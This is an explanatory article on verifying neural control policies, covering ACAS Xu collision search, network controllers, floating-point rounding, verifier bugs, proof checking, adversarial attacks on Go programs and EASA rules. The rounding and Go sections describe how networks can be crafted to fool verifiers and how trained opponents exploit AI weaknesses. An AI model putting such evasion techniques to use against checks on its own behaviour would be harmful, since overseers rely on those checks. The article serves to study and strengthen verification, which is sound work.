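Most properties that researchers check on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks concern a single decision, such as commanding a turn when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) instead checked whether an aircraft that follows the networks' advice can still come close to a collision.

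The model assumes conditions that favor the system. The intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are exact, and the aircraft follows each advisory immediately. The search works backwards from near collisions, in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and have no vertical separation.

1. Divide all near-collision states into about 1.27 million small sets.
2. For each set, compute the states that could have led to it one second earlier.
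3. Round these states to a grid, run the network at each grid point, and keep the points where it gives the advisory that leads to the near collision.
4. Repeat until no states remain, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart, which is where encounters begin.
5. If the search gets back to such a start, simulate the encounter without rounding to see whether the near collision is real.

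Finding a real failure usually took less than a minute. In one encounter, the aircraft is already moving out of the path of an intruder behind it when the collision-avoidance system turns it back into that path. Developers often judge these systems by whether they reduce the number of near collisions across many simulations. A system can do well on that measure and still cause some collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

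Bak and Tran also ran random simulations for comparison, in batches of 1.5 million.

| Encounter | Near collisions per 1.5 million random runs | Fastest own aircraft in a near collision, 150 million random runs | Example found by backward search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both aircraft stay at the same altitude | 17.07 | 452 ft/s | 882 ft/s |
| Vertical separation shrinks | 0.07 | 343 ft/s | 964 ft/s |

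At the rate in the second row, a tester would need about 64 million random runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one near collision. The starting points were spread uniformly over the whole operating range, so these rates do not measure how often aircraft would collide in real traffic.

When Bak and Tran limited the aircraft to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, they proved in 32 minutes that no near collision could happen. The proof covers a version of the system that rounds the state before running the network, so a developer who wants the guarantee has to deploy the rounding too. Because the networks were an early prototype, the near collisions are not evidence about later versions.

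### Controllers for computer networks

Verification has also found violations in policies trained by reinforcement learning. In 2021, Eliyahu and colleagues reported violations they had found in controllers for computer networks with a tool called whiRL. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes its successor, whiRL 2.0, and the results of using it on three controllers. Aurora sets how fast a computer sends data, Pensieve picks the quality of streamed video, and DeepRM schedules jobs on a computing cluster. All three performed very well for their time, and their neural networks are small enough to verify.

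For all three, whiRL 2.0 uses bounded model checking, which links k copies of the network, one for each step, and looks for a run of k steps that breaks the requirement. If it finds none, the requirement is proved only for those k steps. For Aurora and Pensieve it also uses k-induction, which can cover runs of any length. The verifier has to prove that the requirement holds for the first k steps of every run, and that k good steps in a row always lead to another good one. A larger k makes the second condition easier to satisfy but the problem harder to solve, because each step adds another copy of the network. Ten copies of a network with 50 ReLUs contain 500 ReLUs.

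*Canopy* (2024) checks the policy during training. It computes certificates for the properties that a congestion controller should have and combines them with the performance reward.

These studies are good evidence that verification can find real violations in learned policies. But they used research controllers and prototype ACAS Xu networks, so they do not show that a check has ever changed a system already in service.

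### Models that don't match the physical system

Marzari and colleagues point out that most verification methods assume the environment's dynamics are known or closely approximated. A real system can differ from the model in ways nobody thought to include. On the physical CartPole in *NFQ2.0*, for example, the starting states probably became harder as training went on, which would not happen in a simulator that resets the cart before each episode.

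Developers can allow for some of this with a set of possible values for each transition probability. The model checker then uses the worst case in every state:

p(s) = max Σ P(s, s′) · p(s′), summed over all next states s′,

where p(s) is the highest possible probability of crashing from s, and the maximum is over all permitted values of P.

In the crash example worked by hand earlier, one wrong number was enough to reverse the verdict. Suppose now that two are uncertain: the probability x of slipping into the risky state, and the probability c of crashing from there. The policy still returns from the risky state with probability 0.7, and the probability of reaching the goal makes up the difference. The crash probability is then

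p₀ = xc / (1 − 0.7x).

With x = c = 0.1, this gives 1.08%, as before. If x and c can each be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.12, the crash probability ranges from 0.68% to 1.57%. A requirement of at most 2% now holds for every model in the set, so the developer no longer has to know the exact values. A requirement of at most 1.5% held in the original model but fails for some models in the set, although the policy hasn't changed.

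Narrower sets need more data. To estimate a probability near 0.1 with 95% confidence, a tester needs about 860 observations for a margin of 0.02 and about 3,500 for a margin of 0.01. The policy enters the risky state only about once in ten tries, so collecting 860 observations there takes about 8,000 runs. By then, the tester would know x to within about 0.006, and the crash probability would lie between 0.80% and 1.38%. Counting the crashes in those 8,000 runs would give a slightly narrower range, about 0.85% to 1.30%. The advantage of the uncertain model is that the tester can reuse it for another requirement, or for another policy that takes the same actions in these states.

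The worst case can also be too pessimistic, because the calculation lets each state have its own worst values. A single cause, such as a worn tyre, might shift all the probabilities together and rule out some of those combinations. If the true values lie outside the set, the guarantee fails just as it would with a single wrong number.

Marzari and colleagues list what a guarantee should cover as an open problem. A guarantee could apply to the policy alone, to the policy in one environment, or to a whole set of environments.

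### Rounding

Most verifiers prove properties of a network that computes with exact real numbers. But computers round the result of nearly every operation, so the order of operations can change the answer. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give the example of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ in double precision, the more accurate of the two common number formats. A computer working from left to right gets 0, because the format cannot represent 2⁵³ + 1 and the computer rounds it down to 2⁵³. If it subtracts first, it gets 1.

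Rounding can change what a network decides when its two highest outputs are almost equal. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used this to refute results from the verifier MIPVerify. They darkened a picture until the verifier could barely prove that no small change to it would alter the network's answer. They then took the permitted change that came closest to altering the answer and added tiny random changes until the network gave a wrong answer.

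The experiment tried the attack on 64 pictures with each of five ways of running the same network, and it succeeded in 82 of the 320 combinations. It worked on 32 of the 64 pictures with the method that had the largest rounding errors but on only 8 with the most resistant method, so a proof that holds on one computer can fail on another.

Rounding error is probably a small risk for most control policies. The failures occur at the very edge of what the verifier proved, and a policy that rates two actions almost equally usually loses little by taking the other one. Rounding error matters more when the proof has almost no margin, as when a certificate only just stays above zero. Jia and Rinard warn that proving the property with a guessed margin guarantees nothing, because the size of the error depends on the network. The developer needs a proven bound on the rounding error, or a network that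 uses only coarse, evenly spaced numbers, so that small errors can be rounded away.

Someone who supplies a network could also exploit rounding. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0, and in double precision it is 1. A network that contains such a sum can behave well in one format and badly in the other. Szász and colleagues built networks whose behavior depends on the precision or order of the calculations, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results for these networks. A developer who buys a policy should therefore also test it on the hardware and software that will run it.

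### Bugs in the verifier

A verifier based on a sound algorithm can still report false proofs because of a programming mistake. Such errors are hard to notice because you can check a reported counterexample by running the network on it, but no single run can confirm that no counterexample exists.

In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested verifiers on properties they knew to be false. They trained 26 small networks to give wrong answers on 206 chosen inputs and right answers nearby, so that the usual search methods would not find the errors. Three established verifiers, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou, wrongly verified some of these properties.

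α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT gave false proofs because of a library they both use. It computed bounds as if the windows of an averaging layer always lay exactly side by side, so the bounds were wrong when they didn't. The library's developers have corrected the mistake. Because both verifiers made the same error, their agreement would have falsely reassured a user who compared them. The cause of Marabou's false proofs remains unknown.

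None of the verifiers produced a false proof for the plain, fully connected ReLU networks that most control policies use. This is only mildly reassuring, because the verifiers returned no answer for most of the errors planted in those networks.

In the 2026 verification competition, Ladner and colleagues recorded at least one wrong result or missing counterexample for eight of the 13 tools. α,β-CROWN had one, NeuralSAT had 94, and Agate, an early version of a new tool, had 955. These counts include missing counterexamples, so they do not show how many proofs were false. The organisers can also detect a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample or they know the right answer.

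Rounding complicates even this comparison. Since 2026, a counterexample has had to satisfy the original property exactly to refute another tool's proof. If the network's output misses the required value by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample and a tool that "proved" the opposite both get full points.

### Checking the proof

A developer doesn't have to trust the verifier if it outputs a proof that a separate program checks. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) explains why this is easier than proving the verifier itself correct, which would be nearly infeasible for such a large program.

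The checker has little to do for the two-ReLU network from earlier. When the first ReLU is active and the second inactive, y = x₁ − x₂. Since x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≥ 0, y cannot exceed 1, which contradicts the assumption that y > 1. The verifier may have searched for a long time to find these constraints, but the checker only has to add them up. It then does the same for the other cases and confirms that none is missing.

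The main difficulty with these proofs is the number of cases. Marabou writes each proof as a tree that branches whenever it splits a problem into cases, and *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the number of splits can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes how to make proofs smaller by deleting intermediate results that the final proof doesn't use.

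The checker can have bugs too. Marabou's built-in checker uses rounded arithmetic, according to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), so researchers wrote another in Imandra, a language that lets them prove the checker correct. This precaution is worthwhile because Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, found soundness defects in three proof checkers and five solvers from other areas of verification, including the widely used solver z3.

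Ladner and colleagues name mandatory proofs as a long-term goal for the competition.

### Opponents that look for weaknesses

Some policies face opponents who want them to fail. The best-documented case is the board game Go, where programs have played far better than any human for years. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It won more than 97% of its games by leading KataGo into serious blunders rather than by playing Go well. The strategy also worked against other superhuman programs, and human experts could learn it.

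In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) examined three defences. Each stopped or might have stopped the original attack, so the researchers trained new opponents against the defended programs.

| Defence | Result against new opponents |
|---|---|
| Train KataGo on positions from the known attack | One opponent won 91% of games against the version from December 2023. Another won 56% against the version from May 2024, even with a very deep search |
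| Alternate nine times between training an attacker and training the defender | A new opponent won 81% of games, with less than 5% of the computing power spent on the defender |
| Use a different type of neural network | The program still lost to the same kind of attack |

The defenders had learned to beat the particular opponents they trained against. In the second experiment, the final defender beat all the earlier attackers but lost to new ones that used variations a human would hardly notice.

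KataGo's record against ordinary players did not reveal any of this. An average weights each situation by how often it comes up in the tests, but an opponent can make a rare situation come up in every game. If a policy loses to only one strategy in a million, random testing will measure a failure rate of about 0.0001%, but an opponent who finds that strategy will win every time.

Bounds on failure rates from random runs don't apply when an opponent can choose the situation. A tester should train an opponent against the finished policy, and train a new one after each defence is added. Failing to find a winning opponent is still only weak evidence that none exists. A model checker could cover every opponent by treating the opponent's moves as free choices and computing the worst case, but a Go board has 361 points, each empty, black or white, which gives about 10¹⁷² arrangements, too many to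 check one by one.

How much this matters depends on the task. Tseng and colleagues' opponents could query the network without limit during training, and they had a clear reason to. Nobody is trying to outwit a policy that schedules bridge repairs, so its average failure rate is much more informative. A trading program or a drone that must evade pursuers is closer to the Go case.

### Policies with memory

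Most verifiers treat a policy as a function of its current input, but a recurrent policy's output also depends on its hidden state. Marzari and colleagues say that such a policy has a violation at an observation o if some hidden state h in the set H* makes the output f(h, o) forbidden. H* contains only the hidden states that some real history can produce.

H* is hard to find. In CartPole without the two velocities, for example, a verifier could put a box around all the hidden states, but the box would include combinations that no history produces, such as a memory of the pole swinging left and right at once. The policy might choose a bad action in one of these impossible states, and the verifier would then report a violation that can never happen. If the verifier uses only hidden states recorded in test runs, it may miss some that occur in deployment.

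Carr and colleagues avoid the problem by rounding the memory to extract finite-state controllers, but a memory of 64 rounded numbers can still have up to 3 × 10³⁰ states. The alternative is to track the hidden state and the environment together, step by step, which requires a known model and becomes less precise over time.

Transformers, the networks behind language models, are also difficult to verify because they use operations that straight-line bounds approximate poorly and because they take in a history of varying length.

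### Policies in teams

When several policies act in the same environment, the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of policies. Five drones with five actions each have 3,125 joint actions, and ten have almost 10 million. Each drone usually sees only part of the environment, so it often needs memory.

If each policy acts on its own observations, a verifier can check the policies separately and in parallel. Marzari and colleagues point out that it is an open question when separate checks are enough to make the team safe. For example, two drones that each provably never enter an occupied cell can still collide by entering the same empty cell at the same moment. The requirement and the model therefore have to cover both drones. A developer who retrains either policy also has to redo the proof about the pair, because the other policy now runs alongside a different one.

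### What aviation regulators accept

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing rules for machine learning in aviation. It uses the term "learning assurance" for the evidence that a developer has trained and checked a component properly. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) explains that the developer's argument depends heavily on the operational design domain, a description of the conditions in which the component must work. EASA sets the objectives, but there are no regulatory guidelines yet on which tools and methods a developer can use to meet them.

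EASA published a proposal for detailed specifications on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). The proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, and Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that EASA will add reinforcement learning later.

EASA (2026) has since released a draft of another concept paper that does include reinforcement learning. The draft also covers advanced automation, in which the human user may be far away or absent, a category that would include many learned control policies. Comments were due by 12 August 2026. The paper is technical guidance, not a binding rule.

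Developers who want approval for a learned policy therefore cannot yet use an official list to show how much assurance a model-checking result or a million failure-free runs provides. They have to make that argument themselves, including why the requirement is complete and why the model matches the aircraft.
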